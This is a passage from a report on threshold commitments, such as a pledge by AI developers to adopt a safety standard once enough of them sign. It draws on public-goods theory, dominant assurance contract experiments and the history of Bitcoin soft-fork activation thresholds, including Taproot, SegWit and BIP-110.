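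Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, analyse this mechanism using the example of neighbours who want a streetlight. Suppose the light costs 1 and each of two neighbours values it at 0.6. If each offers 0.5, they get the light, and neither can gain by offering a different amount. But if each offers nothing, neither can gain by acting alone, because that neighbour would have to pay the full 1 for a light they value at 0.6. Both outcomes are equilibria, although both neighbours prefer the first.

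Bagnoli and Lipman argue that sensible neighbours would not get stuck in the outcome where the light isn't built. Neither should offer more than 0.6, since offering less is never worse and sometimes better. Each therefore knows that the other will cover at most 0.6 of the cost, so an offer below 0.4 cannot get the light built. Once both rule out these offers, the only outcomes left are those in which they build the light. Bagnoli and Lipman prove that this holds for any number of neighbours, as long as the light is worth more to them in total than it costs.

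The proof assumes that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else. Bagnoli and Lipman acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, and that people who lack this knowledge may offer too little. The proof also assumes that people lose nothing by making an offer that fails. A developer that signs a threshold commitment may have to pay lawyers, consult its board and answer to investors. If it expects nobody else to sign, it saves that trouble by refusing. Its rivals can reason the same way, and then nobody signs, as each of them expected. In Tabarrok's town, the trouble of walking to the town hall is enough to have this effect.

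The mechanism also becomes less reliable when people can buy a smaller version of the project. Suppose two neighbours each value a first streetlight at 1 and a second at 0.7. One light costs 1 and two cost 2.3. The second light is worth building because it adds 1.4 in value and costs 1.3 more. But to pay for both lights, at least one neighbour has to contribute 1.15 or more. If that neighbour gives 1 less, the remaining money still covers the first light, so the neighbour saves 1 and loses only 0.7. Bagnoli and Lipman suggest collecting the money in rounds, one light at a time, and stopping if a round falls short.

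Developers could run into the same problem with a standard that comes in degrees. If a commitment to thirty days of testing automatically drops to twenty when too few developers support it, a developer can withhold support and still get most of what it wants. Developers could instead commit separately to the first twenty days and to ten more, with a threshold for each step.

### Paying signers if the threshold fails

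Tabarrok proposes to eliminate the "nobody signs" outcome by paying people who sign a contract that fails. In this dominant assurance contract, a sponsor makes the same offer to N people and sets a threshold of K acceptances. If fewer than K accept, the sponsor pays F to each person who accepted. If K or more accept, each of them pays the sponsor S, and the sponsor supplies something worth V to everybody, where V is more than S.

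In the six-developer example, the sponsor could be a foundation that promises 0.2 to every signer if the threshold is not met. The developers still bear the cost of the standard, so S is not needed. In the coordination version with a threshold of four, a signer now gets 0.2 if the commitment fails and at least 0.5 if it succeeds, while a developer that refuses before activation gets 0. Even a developer that expects nobody else to sign would sign to collect the 0.2. Signing is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the others do.

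If all the developers see this, they all sign, the commitment activates and the foundation pays nothing. Tabarrok compares the promise to a guarantee of bank deposits, which can prevent a bank run and so never have to be paid. In theory the payment can be very small, because it only has to exceed the cost of signing, such as legal work, not the much larger cost of following the standard.

The payment does not prevent free-riding. In the dilemma version with a threshold of six, signing is dominant, because a signer gets either 0.2 or 3.5 and a refuser gets nothing. With a threshold of three, a developer still does better by staying out once three others have signed. Tabarrok shows that when K is below N, exactly K people accept in every equilibrium where nobody randomises, as long as success is worth more to them than it costs. Acceptance is dominant at a lower threshold only if the sponsor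 can withhold the benefit from those who refuse. A standard whose signers share test results only with each other would partly meet that condition.

The payment also doesn't guarantee success when the sponsor doesn't know how much people want the project. In Tabarrok's example, each person's private value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A sponsor maximizing profit sets the threshold at about half the group, and the contract succeeds only about half the time. The forum post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* gives a similar reason to doubt that such contracts can raise much money: it is hard to identify many people who value a project above some minimum. With six large companies, a sponsor could at least ask each one how much it wants the project, though a company might well understate its interest to get easier terms.

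### Refunds and bonuses in the laboratory

Experiments support the prediction that refunds alone leave many worthwhile projects unfunded. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) gave groups of ten students two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each student privately learned how much the project was worth to them, between 20 and 100, and received that amount if the group reached the target, even if they had given nothing. Students could see the running total and give as often as they liked, but could not take money back. Every project was worth well over 300 in total to its group.

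With a refund but no bonus, the groups funded 43.5% of the projects. When students also received a bonus of 20% of what they had offered to a failed project, the rate rose to 60.5%. With a bonus only for offers made in the first minute, it was 67.0%, but the difference between the two bonuses was not statistically significant. A bonus of 10% was less effective than one of 20%.

Failed projects also came closer to their target when there was a bonus. Without one, a failed project fell short by 86 on average, and about two students in ten gave nothing to it. With the 20% bonus, the average shortfall was 29, and fewer than one in ten gave nothing. This is roughly what one would expect if refunds alone left some groups stuck near "nobody gives" and the bonus got them out. The remaining problem was that students who could earn the bonus at any moment tended to wait. The typical project was only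 ten seconds from the deadline when it first reached the point where one more student could profitably complete it. With the early bonus, it reached that point after about a minute.

When there was no bonus, students who saw little giving in the first minute were less likely to give in the second. The organiser of a threshold commitment might therefore benefit from getting the keenest developers to sign first and publishing their names. Cason and colleagues quote similar advice from Benjamin Franklin, who told fundraisers to start with the people they were sure would give, then show the list of donors to people they were unsure about.

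A newer experiment by the same three economists is closer to the dilemma with a threshold below six. Several owners each decided whether to sell an asset to a buyer who needed a minimum number of assets. Owners who held out could earn more than those who sold, so free-riding remained tempting. Tabarrok's blog post *Breaking Ground* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) reports that a payment to willing sellers after a failed deal nevertheless increased sales by 35% in the second half of the sessions, and that groups met the threshold nearly twice as often.

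Tabarrok invented the mechanism and is an author of both experiments, so independent replications would be valuable. Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, had already tested the idea without him and found that people responded to the bonus as the theory predicted, but with systematic deviations. All of these experiments were laboratory games in which individuals pledged small sums without having to consult a board or shareholders.

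### When parties have to do different things

A threshold commitment requires the same thing of every signer, but sometimes the best outcome requires the parties to do different things. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020) models firms that choose between a more valuable technology and a less valuable one. In one example, two firms that choose differently earn 5 and 1. If they choose the same technology, they compete for the same customers and earn less from it.

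Before choosing a technology, a firm can pay to arrange a deal in which the two firms take different technologies and the one with the better technology compensates the other. If arranging the deal costs 0.1, compensation of 1.95 leaves each firm with 2.95. A firm that accepts the deal and then breaks it pays a penalty. In groups of more than two, the deal takes effect only if every member accepts, which amounts to a threshold of unanimity.

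Ogbo and colleagues then let firms imitate whichever strategies earn more. Firms that propose deals become common when deals are cheap to arrange, penalties are large enough and competition is severe. But proposing deals does not succeed in groups of five where all five can use the better technology without hurting one another. There, the better technology earns a firm just as much if it adopts alone, so a commitment has no risk to remove. The result therefore doesn't count against having every developer commit to the same standard in a stag hunt, where adopting alone is risky.

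Compensation is more useful in the dilemma with a threshold of three, where signers get 0.5 and outsiders get 3. If each outsider paid one signer 1.25, all six would get 1.75, and developers would have less reason to hold out for a free ride. But the outsiders would have to commit to these payments before the threshold was met, because afterwards they would gain nothing by paying.

The model also includes firms that accept other firms' deals but never propose any, so they benefit without helping to arrange them. The same could happen with a safety standard, since someone has to draft the text, collect the signatures and pay for the counting. A government or foundation could take on this work if no developer will.

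### Thresholds set by nature

The number of signatures a commitment requires is a participation threshold, which the parties choose and can all read. A danger threshold is the point at which harm occurs, and it exists even if no one knows where it is. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg's *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014) concerns a danger threshold. An AI counterpart might be the number of developers that must restrain themselves to prevent a disaster.

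Uncertainty about a danger threshold can destroy cooperation that would otherwise be stable. Suppose averting a disaster is worth 5 to each of the six developers, and each again loses 2.5 by adopting the standard. If everyone knows that four adopters are needed, exactly four adopters is a stable outcome, because any adopter that left would gain 2.5 but lose 5. Now suppose the number needed is equally likely to be two, three, four, five or six. However many others have adopted, one more adopter has at most a one-in-five chance of bringing the total to the number needed. Its expected benefit is then at most 1, which is less than the 2.5 it would lose by adopting. Nobody adopts, although each of the six would be better off by 2.5 if they all adopted together.

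A participation threshold can restore cooperation even if nobody learns more about the danger. Without a threshold, a developer that refuses to join reduces the chance of safety by only a fifth. If the six sign a commitment that requires all six, a developer that refuses ends the arrangement and gets 0 instead of 2.5. A threshold of four is also worthwhile for its signers, who each expect 0.5, but it leaves two developers outside and a 40% chance that four adopters are too few.

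The advantage depends on an exact participation threshold. If the text requires "most leading developers" to sign without listing them, a developer can't tell whether its own signature is needed, and it may again decide to leave it to others to adopt the standard.

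## Supermajority thresholds in Bitcoin's rule changes

Bitcoin's developers have attached exact participation thresholds to rule changes since 2012. Bitcoin is a digital currency that no company or central bank controls, so nobody can order its users to adopt a new rule on a certain day. Developers instead write the rule, the threshold and usually a deadline into software, and every computer running it counts the support independently.

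### Blocks, miners and nodes

Bitcoin records payments in a chain of blocks, each holding a batch of transactions and a reference to the previous block. Miners compete to add the next block by doing enormous numbers of calculations, and one succeeds about every ten minutes. A miner with a tenth of the computing power adds about a tenth of the blocks, and collects new bitcoins and transaction fees for each one. Most miners join pools, whose operators assemble the blocks, so a few operators control most of the computing power.

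Nodes are computers that check each block and reject it if it breaks a rule. Exchanges, merchants and many ordinary users rely on them. If the nodes reject a miner's block, the miner's work is wasted, because nobody will accept the coins earned from that block.

A soft fork tightens Bitcoin's rules, so some blocks that used to be valid no longer are. A node that hasn't upgraded accepts every block made under the new rules, because those blocks also satisfy the old ones, but it also accepts some blocks that upgraded nodes reject. If a miner produces one of these, upgraded miners ignore it and build on the block before it, while other miners may build on it, creating two chains. A merchant who follows one chain may hand over goods for a payment that doesn't exist on the other, where the buyer can spend the same coins again.

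The outcome of the split depends on which side has more computing power, because nodes follow the valid chain that took the most computation to build. If most miners enforce the tighter rule, their chain pulls ahead and the nodes that haven't upgraded switch to it. If only a minority enforces it, those nodes stay on the other chain, and the split can last. *Soft fork activation*, a history by the technical newsletter publisher Bitcoin Optech, describes such a split in 2012. Fewer than half of recent blocks showed readiness for a rule due on 1 March, so developers postponed it. Some miners still enforced the rule from 1 March, rejected the majority's blocks and built a fairly long chain of their own.

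Each miner therefore does best to follow the same rules as the others, which makes this a coordination game. Once nearly all miners enforce a rule, it is self-enforcing, because a miner that breaks it alone forfeits the new bitcoins it would have earned, which in 2017 were 12.5 per block. The danger comes during the changeover, when only some miners have adopted the rule.

### From BIP 34 to BIP 8

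The earliest soft forks took effect at a block number or date written into the software. *Block v2, Height in Coinbase* (Andresen, 2012), usually called BIP 34 (for Bitcoin Improvement Proposal), instead tied activation to an automatic count of upgraded blocks. It required each block to state its position in the chain, and miners that had upgraded labelled their blocks version 2. Once 750 of the last 1,000 blocks had this label, nodes rejected any version 2 block that didn't state its position correctly, though a miner could still avoid the rule by producing version 1 blocks. Once 950 of the last 1,000 did, nodes rejected new version 1 blocks too. The last version 1 block in the chain dates from 24 March 2013.

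Rejecting every block with an old label was stricter than necessary. In July 2015, six blocks after another soft fork had reached the 95% threshold, a miner produced a block labeled 2 instead of 3, though all its transactions followed the new rules. Other miners built five more blocks on top of it without checking it first. According to Bitcoin Optech, the miners lost over $50,000. The method also handled only one change at a time, and a proposal that fell short of the threshold never expired.

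Wuille, Todd and colleagues (2015) designed a replacement, BIP 9, in *Version bits with timeout and delay*. BIP 9 gives each proposal its own mark, which miners can put in a block's header, so up to 29 proposals can run at the same time. Nodes reject a block only if it breaks the new rule once that rule applies, not for lacking the mark.

Under BIP 9, a proposal starts as "defined". About a month after the software comes out, it becomes "started", and nodes count marked blocks in successive windows of 2,016 blocks (about two weeks). If at least 1,916 blocks in one window (95%) are marked, the proposal is "locked in". After one more window it becomes "active", and nodes enforce the rule. If no window reaches the threshold within about a year, the proposal has "failed".

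The count restarts at zero in each window, so 1,915 marked blocks in one window don't count toward the next. A miner can stop marking its blocks at any time before lock-in, but after lock-in, whether it marks them has no effect on the result.

BIP 8, *Version bits with lock-in by height* (Fry and Dashjr, 2017), keeps these states but replaces the dates with block numbers, because miners write the times in blocks and can get them wrong. Designers of a soft fork can set an earliest activation block, which can extend the locked-in state well beyond one window. BIP 8 also has an optional period of mandatory signalling, in which nodes reject blocks without the mark if too many lack it.

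| | BIP 34 | BIP 9 | BIP 8, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks counted | Last 1,000, recounted after each block | Separate windows of 2,016 | Separate windows of 2,016 |
| Threshold | 750, then 950 | 1,916 (95%) | 1,815 (90%) |
| Delay before the rule applies | None | One window | One window or longer |
| If too few signal | The count continues | Fails after about a year | Fails at a set block, unless signalling is mandatory |

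### What a window measures

Chance determines which miner finds the next block, so a window is a random sample of the miners' computing power. If miners with a share s of that power signal, the expected number of marked blocks is 2,016 × s, with a standard deviation of √(2,016 × s × (1 − s)). At a share of exactly 90%, the expected number is 1,814.4 and the standard deviation is 13.5. The 90% threshold is 1,815 blocks, so about half of all windows reach it. At 92%, the expected number is 1,855, more than three standard deviations above the threshold, and only about one window in 1,500 falls short.

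| Share of computing power that signals | Expected marked blocks | Chance of reaching 1,815 in one window | Chance of reaching it at least once in 26 windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 1,774 | 0.2% | 6% |
| 89% | 1,794 | 7% | 86% |
| 90% | 1,814 | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 91% | 1,835 | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 92% | 1,855 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The last column covers about a year, the minimum that Fry and Dashjr suggest. Because one successful window is enough, steady support of 89% would probably lock in a rule with a nominal 90% threshold.

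A change was more likely to pass by luck under the older method. If 94% of mining power supports a change, a given run of 1,000 blocks has about a 1 in 10 chance of reaching 95%, and nodes checked again after every block. The newer method's 2,016-block window has about a 1 in 40 chance, and nodes check each window only once.

### Why the threshold is so high

A bare majority of computing power can eventually bring the other nodes back to the valid chain, but people may accept invalid payments in the meantime. Recipients usually wait for a payment to gain confirmations, meaning the block that contains it and each block built on top. Towns (2020), in *Modern Soft Fork Activation*, calculates the risk if 80% of miners enforce a new rule and someone produces a block that breaks it. The other 20% have a 4% chance (0.2²) of finding both of the next two blocks, which would give an invalid payment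 three confirmations for a node that hasn't upgraded. The chance falls to 1% if 90% of miners enforce the rule, and to 0.25% if 95% do.

A high threshold also reduces wasted computing power. Matt Corallo (writing as BlueMatt, 2020) explains in *Modern Soft Fork Activation* that miners who haven't upgraded may waste their work on invalid blocks. Bitcoin's security depends partly on that work, so losing it makes the whole network easier to attack.

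In February 2021 Dashjr, posting as luke-jr (2021), proposed lowering the recommended threshold in *BIP 8* from 95% to 90%. Jonas Nick, another developer, simulated how often a node that hadn't upgraded would follow an invalid chain if no more miners upgraded after lock-in. Dashjr then adapted the simulation to longer chains.

| Threshold | Invalid chain of at least 2 blocks | At least 3 blocks | At least 6 blocks |
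|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.22% | 0.17% | 0.0003% |
| 90% | 4.81% | 1.28% | 0.02% |
| 85% | 10.45% | 4.13% | 0.27% |

Dashjr saw little reason to consider chains shorter than six blocks, since six confirmations were the standard minimum. Corallo replied that many people now accept three. At three confirmations, lowering the threshold from 95% to 90% makes the accident about seven times as likely, although Corallo also thought 90% was reasonable. The simulation also assumes the worst about how miners behave after lock-in. Greg Maxwell, who co-wrote BIP 9, suggested using the delay before activation to nag those who hadn't upgraded.

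### The veto that comes with it

Under BIP 9's 95% threshold, 101 unmarked blocks in every window can stop a rule that all the other miners support. With a 90% threshold, it takes 202. In *Moving towards user activated soft fork activation*, Fry (2017, posting as shaolinfry) called this a natural veto and thought that neglect alone could trigger it. He pointed out that 5.72% of Windows computers still ran Windows XP, which four newer versions had replaced. If miners upgraded as slowly, a rule would miss the 95% threshold even if nobody opposed it.

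Towns doubted that miners were so negligent. He recalled a soft fork in 2016 for which the share of unmarked blocks fell from 100% to 61%, 54% and then 3.4% in consecutive windows. But the 3.4% is weak evidence about contested changes. For the next soft fork, SegWit, the share of marked blocks peaked far below 95% under the ordinary BIP 9 rules, before other pressures brought SegWit into force in 2017.

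Corallo was willing to accept long delays in return for safety. He proposed a year of signalling with a 95% threshold. If that failed, there would be six months to investigate why and then, if the change still made sense, up to 24 more months before compulsory activation, so the whole process could take 42 months. A reply in *Modern Soft Fork Activation*, the mailing-list thread about his plan, objected that years of delay would be worse than a brief loss of computing power, which miners would soon correct because they were losing money. A threshold that protects against splits can therefore be hard to justify when long delays do harm.

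### Taproot's activation in 2021

The Taproot soft fork made complex transactions cheaper and harder to tell apart from ordinary ones. It had broad support, but developers disagreed over whether signalling should become mandatory if miners were slow. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *Taproot Locks In*, they compromised on Speedy Trial, which gave miners three months to reach 90% signalling in one window. If the miners fell short, developers expected to try again with a different mechanism.

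Bitcoin Core, the project behind the most widely used node software, set the terms in version 0.21.1. Counting would begin with the first window after 24 April 2021, and windows starting after 11 August would not count. If a window reached the threshold, the rule would apply from block 709,632, expected in November.

The miners reached the threshold in the third window. On 12 June, Pieter Wuille, one of Taproot's developers, announced that block 687,284 had brought the count to 1,815, according to ForkLog's *Bitcoin miners have met the conditions for Taproot activation* (2021). That was the window's 1,845th block, so only 30 had lacked the mark, and the remaining 171 could no longer change the result.

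Taproot then stayed locked in for eleven windows, instead of the one that BIP 9 provides. Miners' signals don't indicate whether exchanges and other users have upgraded their nodes, and a rule is safe to rely on only if most of those nodes enforce it. According to Corallo, miners' enforcement keeps the chain from splitting while users upgrade. With the longer delay, developers could count signals soon after publishing the software and still give users about five months to install it.

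Nodes began enforcing the rule on 14 November 2021. Several large pools weren't yet including Taproot payments in their blocks, which Bitcoin Optech (2021) took as a possible sign that they had signalled without being ready.

### A vote or a report of readiness

Developers disagree about what a miner's signal means. In Bitcoin Core's *version bits miners faq* (2016), it means that the miner can check blocks against the new rule. The developer Michael Folkson, quoted in Timón's *On the regularity of soft forks* (2021), wrote that signalling "is not voting for the soft fork or expressing support". On this view, the wider community has to agree on a rule first, and the count of signals only establishes when the rule is safe to enforce. A miner that dislikes the rule but can follow it should therefore signal.

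Fry defended this view by separating the roles of miners and nodes. Miners choose which valid transactions to include, but nodes decide what is valid, so miners have no special right to approve a rule. He also thought that treating signals as votes was bad for miners. The public would press them to decide for everyone, and a miner that preferred not to take part could end up alone in blocking a feature that others only wanted the option of using.

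Others think that miners' support matters in its own right. Voskuil (2021), in *Trinary Version Signaling for softfork upgrades*, argues that activating a soft fork without most of the computing power just splits the chain. Anyone who wants a rule enforced can mine or pay others to mine, and he calls this "your vote", although he describes Bitcoin as a market and not a democracy. A blog post, *A Model for Bitcoin Soft Fork Activation*, gives miners a say because their signals are easy to count and because they lose money quickly if they choose a chain that users reject. But it leaves ultimate control with users, who should be able to force a change that miners refuse.

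Bitcoin's own documents support both readings. Andresen described his method as a way for the network to consent collectively to an upgrade, and a later proposal for a more flexible version of BIP 9 is titled *Generalized version bits voting*. Bitcoin Core's announcement of the Taproot software, *release 0.21.1* (2021), referred to miners who "signal readiness", while the software's release notes referred to blocks that "signal support". CoinDesk (2021) said a marked block came from a miner "in favor of the upgrade", then described the same mark as a signal of readiness.

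The release notes also said miners could signal manually before upgrading, as long as they upgraded before block 709,632. A miner that signaled this way was promising to be ready in November, which is closer to signing a threshold commitment than to reporting what software it was running.

Whatever the mark officially means, a miner that opposes a rule has good reason not to mark its blocks, because marks help bring the rule into force. Its unmarked blocks then look the same as those of a miner that hasn't upgraded or hasn't paid attention. Billy Tetrud, who started the discussion that Voskuil joined, proposed letting miners mark their opposition as well. If nobody objected, 60% support would be enough, and the threshold would rise as opposition grew. Dashjr saw no need for the extra mark, since in his view users coordinate soft forks and miners have no particular say in them. A few months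 earlier, however, he had suggested that miners might also be "making a decision" if a soft fork affected only them.

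## Whether mandatory signalling secures readiness

An unmarked block counts against a new rule, whether the miner objects to the rule or has not upgraded. During a mandatory signalling period, nodes that enforce the change reject unmarked blocks, so a miner that withholds the mark risks losing the income from its work. This gives even an indifferent miner a reason to signal. But a miner can add the mark without changing anything else, so signalling can spread without more miners becoming able to follow the rule.

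### The final window

BIP 8, which Fry wrote with Luke Dashjr, makes mandatory signalling depend on a setting called "lockinontimeout". If the setting is false and no window reaches the threshold before the deadline, the change fails. If it is true, the last window before the deadline becomes a "must signal" window. With a threshold of 1,815 out of 2,016 blocks, nodes accept the first 201 unmarked blocks in that window and reject any more. The change then locks in automatically and takes effect at least one window later.

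A chain can pass this test only if at least 1,815 of its blocks in that window carry the mark, so the count is no longer evidence about miners in general. Enforcing nodes would record at least 90% support whether nearly every miner had upgraded or a small group had kept mining by itself, though the small group would take far longer to finish the window.

The allowance of 201 unmarked blocks was a late addition. An earlier version required the mark on every block, and in *BIP8*, Anthony Towns (posting as ajtowns, 2020) described how reluctant miners could exploit that. One of them produces an unmarked block at the start of the window, and the others build on it for a few hours. They then ask users to turn the setting off so that this work isn't wasted, and promise to activate the rule anyway. The threshold at the time was 95%, which allowed 100 unmarked blocks. If the miners omit the mark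 from the last 100 blocks of the window, 101 blocks are unmarked and the change fails by one block. Users can then either discard two weeks of blocks or start again.

Requiring every block to carry the mark could also split nodes that were set to enforce the same rule. Suppose 97% of blocks in the final window carried the mark. A node that only checked whether enough blocks were marked would activate the rule, while a node that required 100% would reject the chain because of the first unmarked block. With the allowance for some unmarked blocks, both nodes accept the same chain. Jonas Nick checked this on a large number of randomly generated chains, and Dashjr came to regard the change as a bug fix.

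Towns also wanted users to have time to react. When he discussed BIP 8 with luke-jr in 2020, the draft had one more window after the deadline, and the last block of that window could decide which rules applied to the next block. Moving mandatory signalling one window earlier, to just before the deadline, gave users two weeks between the result and the rule taking effect.

Fry and Dashjr recommend mandatory signalling for any change that a non-negligible share of miners opposes on political grounds. They also warn that enforcing nodes may spend a long time on a chain with less computing power behind it, and may have to seek each other out to stay connected. These problems are most likely when many miners oppose the change, so mandatory signalling is riskiest in the cases for which they recommend it.

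### The argument over Taproot

In 2021 some developers wanted a mandatory signalling period for Taproot. *Mandatory activation of taproot deployment* (BIP 343) proposed counting miners' signals from block 681,408 to block 760,032, a span of 39 windows or about 18 months. Signalling would have been mandatory only in the last window, and only if miners had missed the 90% threshold in all the earlier ones.

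The case for mandatory signalling starts with the fact that a high threshold lets a minority of miners veto a change. Taproot seemed to have overwhelming support, but such a minority could have blocked it indefinitely without a mandatory period at the end. The plan for mandatory signalling gave long notice because a mandatory deadline in 2017 had left people only a few months to prepare. It also used the same mark, threshold and earliest activation block as Speedy Trial, the three-month attempt that Bitcoin Core chose. This meant that nodes running either version would apply the rule from the same block if miners signalled early, which they did.

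Opponents worried mainly about a chain split. Folkson (2021), in *Yesterday's Taproot activation meeting on lockinontimeout (LOT)*, reports that a first meeting had seemed to favour leaving the setting off, and that developers held a second on 16 February to examine the arguments properly. In the exchange that followed, Folkson argued that competent exchanges could manage the risk of a short split, and that a lasting improvement was worth some bad publicity. Corallo (2021) replied in the same thread that the risk was "millions of user dollars", because payments can vanish when nodes switch from one chain to another. Corallo would rather have dropped Taproot than see widely used node programs ship different rules, according to a message quoted by Prayank (2021).

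Leaving the setting off in Bitcoin Core could not rule out a split either, because anybody can run software that has it on. Woosley (2021), who favoured leaving it off, was answering people who made this point and added that several prominent figures had already promised to enforce mandatory signalling whatever happened. Jeremy Rubin, posting as Jeremy (2021), noted that supporters of the setting were easier to count than opponents. A node that has the setting on must have upgraded, unless its operator is lying, whereas a node without it might belong to someone who prefers voluntary signalling or someone who hasn't upgraded.

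A miner that dislikes the rule can also object to mandatory signalling itself. While signalling is voluntary, its unmarked blocks are counted, but in the mandatory window it has to display the mark or risk its income. If the mark is a vote, the miner can't vote no, though if the mark only reports readiness, a miner that is ready can display it honestly.

Towns nevertheless preferred signalling to a plain flag day, on which nodes start enforcing a rule at a certain block without it. In *Exploring alternative activation mechanisms* (2021), he imagines a soft fork that secretly favours the owner of a mining patent. The people who know about the patent can't explain why they object because they have signed confidentiality agreements. After a plain flag day, some nodes would enforce the rule and others would not, yet both groups could follow the same chain for months because no miner would risk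 producing a block that broke the rule. Meanwhile, users would start relying on the rule to protect their coins. Once the patent became public, many people would want to drop the rule, but doing so would let anyone take those coins.

With mandatory marks, the blocks show whether the change has activated, and any split happens at a known point before anyone relies on the new rule. Opponents can use the same method with software that rejects marked blocks. Towns also foresaw a case in which only "a small number of rabid advocates" would enforce a flag day and someone would call their bluff.

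### SegWit in 2017

SegWit moved signatures into a separate part of each block, which fixed an old flaw in how Bitcoin identifies transactions and made room for more of them. Miners had been able to signal support for it since late 2016, but too few did. In March 2017 Fry published BIP 148. From 1 August, nodes running it would reject every block that did not signal for SegWit, until SegWit locked in. BIP 148 had no threshold, so it did not depend on miners' agreement. The threat was that enough exchanges and merchants would run it to make non-signalling blocks worthless.

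In May, miners with more than 80% of the computing power joined dozens of Bitcoin companies in the New York Agreement, which called for activating SegWit at an 80% threshold and then enlarging Bitcoin's blocks within six months. That month, James Hilliard wrote BIP 91, which used a second mark and a much shorter window. Once 269 of 336 blocks (80%, in a little over two days) carried the second mark, nodes running BIP 91 would wait another 336 blocks and then reject any block without SegWit's own mark. Towns considers this a safer way to lower a threshold than changing the original number, because the first mark still reaches 95% on nodes that don't recognise the second.

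BIP 91 reached its threshold around 21 July and took effect on 23 July. Almost every block then signalled for SegWit, so nodes running BIP 148 had no blocks to reject on 1 August. SegWit itself took effect on 24 August.

People still disagree about why the miners shifted. BIP 343 says that BIP 148 gave them a reason to act in time, and the dates fit, since BIP 91 came into force nine days before BIP 148's deadline. But most of the miners had already promised to adopt SegWit in return for larger blocks, and BIP 91 used the threshold they had agreed on. If they shifted because of that deal, the deadline only made them act sooner. Nobody learned how many exchanges would have stayed with BIP 148 after a split, so the strength of the threat is unknown. The miners didn't get their larger blocks, because the organisers cancelled the block size increase in November.

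Towns's history complicates both explanations. SegWit happened to disable the covert form of ASICBoost, a patented shortcut that made some mining hardware more efficient. Towns thinks this was a reasonable objection to SegWit, and that developers could have paused and changed the design with little downside. They kept to the existing plan, and some of SegWit's opponents left to start a separate currency, Bitcoin Cash, on the day of BIP 148's deadline. So even the successful case ended in a split, although most of Bitcoin's miners and users stayed together.

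### BIP-110 in August 2026

Images and other files have taken up space in Bitcoin's blocks since 2022, and every node has to process them. In *BIP 110*, Ohm (2025) proposed a soft fork that would limit most data fields to 256 bytes for one year. The activation threshold was 55%, or 1,109 blocks in a window. Ohm thought this low threshold suitable because the problem was urgent and the rule would expire. In *ReducedData Temporary Softfork (BIP-110/RDTS)*, a request to add the rule to Bitcoin Core, the proposer hoped that activation would heal the community's divide.

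If no window reached 55%, signalling would become mandatory from block 961,632 to block 963,647, and the limits would apply from block 965,664. CVJ.ch (2026) describes 1,109 marked blocks within the mandatory window as enough, but Ohm's specification makes every unmarked block in that window invalid. BIP 8's formula would have allowed 907 unmarked blocks (2,016 − 1,109). At BIP-110's level of support, 97.5% of blocks were unmarked, so using up that allowance would have taken about 930 blocks and delayed the split by about six and a half days.

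Bitcoin Magazine's *BIP-110 Signaling Monitor* counted 13 marked blocks among the first 646 of the last voluntary window, or 2.01%. The window ended with 51 out of 2,016, or 2.53%, and supporters went ahead anyway.

On 8 August AntPool, one of the largest mining pools, produced an unmarked block 961,632. Most nodes accepted it, but BIP-110 nodes rejected it and followed a rival block from a group of miners called Roughnecks. The BIP-110 chain gained one more block and then stopped, while the main chain continued at its usual pace. Roughnecks quit early on 9 August, and by that afternoon the BIP-110 chain was 111 blocks behind.

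When Atack (2026), in *BIP 110*, suggested closing the proposal's file, a supporter, Greg Tonoski, objected that about 18,000 nodes were enforcing the rule and that he was still accepting payments on their chain. But nodes can only choose among the blocks that miners give them. A miner loses money when nodes reject its block only if it can't sell the coins to anyone else, and according to CVJ.ch, no large exchange or custodian had announced support for the BIP-110 chain.

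The stall was so severe because Bitcoin nodes adjust mining difficulty only once every 2,016 blocks, aiming at one block every ten minutes. A chain that loses most of its miners keeps the old difficulty until it finishes those blocks. The mandatory signalling window began right after an adjustment, so the chain had nearly all of them left to mine.

| Share of the earlier computing power | Average time per block | Time to finish 2,016 blocks |
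|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 minutes | 14 days |
| 55% | 18 minutes | 25 days |
| 2.53% | 6.6 hours | 553 days |
| 0.15% | 4.6 days | about 26 years |

The chain would have needed until February 2028 to complete a window that normally takes two weeks, even if everyone who signalled had stayed. They did not, and Dashjr estimates in *Draft BIP* that the remaining computing power is about 0.15% and the wait about 25 years. Towns calculated a wait of 150 years from a rate of one block every four weeks.

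The supporters restarted their chain at the end of August with a hard fork, a change that existing nodes reject, so even people already running BIP-110 software had to upgrade. From block 961,640 the chain used a different mining calculation, BLAKE2b, which existing Bitcoin mining machines can't perform. The first block under the new rules needed about four million times fewer calculations than the one before.

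Dashjr maintains that the restarted chain is the real Bitcoin and that the other miners left it by producing invalid blocks. CryptoPotato's *Ripple CTO Emeritus* reports that David Schwartz, the former technology chief of the payments company Ripple, disagrees. He thinks the supporters moved from governance to attack when they refused to accept defeat. One supporter replied that nobody had been forced to follow. The supporters were right that the unmarked blocks were invalid under the rules in their own software, but this gave other people no reason to join them.

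Suppose a miner thinks there is a probability x that buyers will end up on the enforcing chain. Just after a split both chains are equally hard to mine, so the miner expects to earn more on the enforcing chain only if x is above one half. This is the hunters' problem from the start of the report, because buyers and miners are all guessing where the others will be. In July 2017 miners with most of the computing power had publicly promised to activate SegWit, and x was high. In August 2026 a miner could look up the 2.53% and conclude that x was close to zero.

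### Miners that signalled and did not check

In the July 2015 Bitcoin split, miners built on a wrongly labelled block without checking it, even though 95% of recent blocks were labelled as coming from upgraded miners. Several shorter splits followed (Bitcoin Optech, 2021).

Bitcoin.org estimated in an alert at the time that roughly half the computing power was mining without fully checking blocks. These miners started work on the next block as soon as they heard of a new one, because a competitor might get ahead while they checked it. Miners that hadn't upgraded made up only 5% of the total, so even if all of them were skipping the checks, the other 45% must have come from miners that had signalled. Close to half of the signallers therefore weren't fully checking blocks. Many of them may well have installed the new software, but they didn't wait for it to check a block before mining the next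 one.

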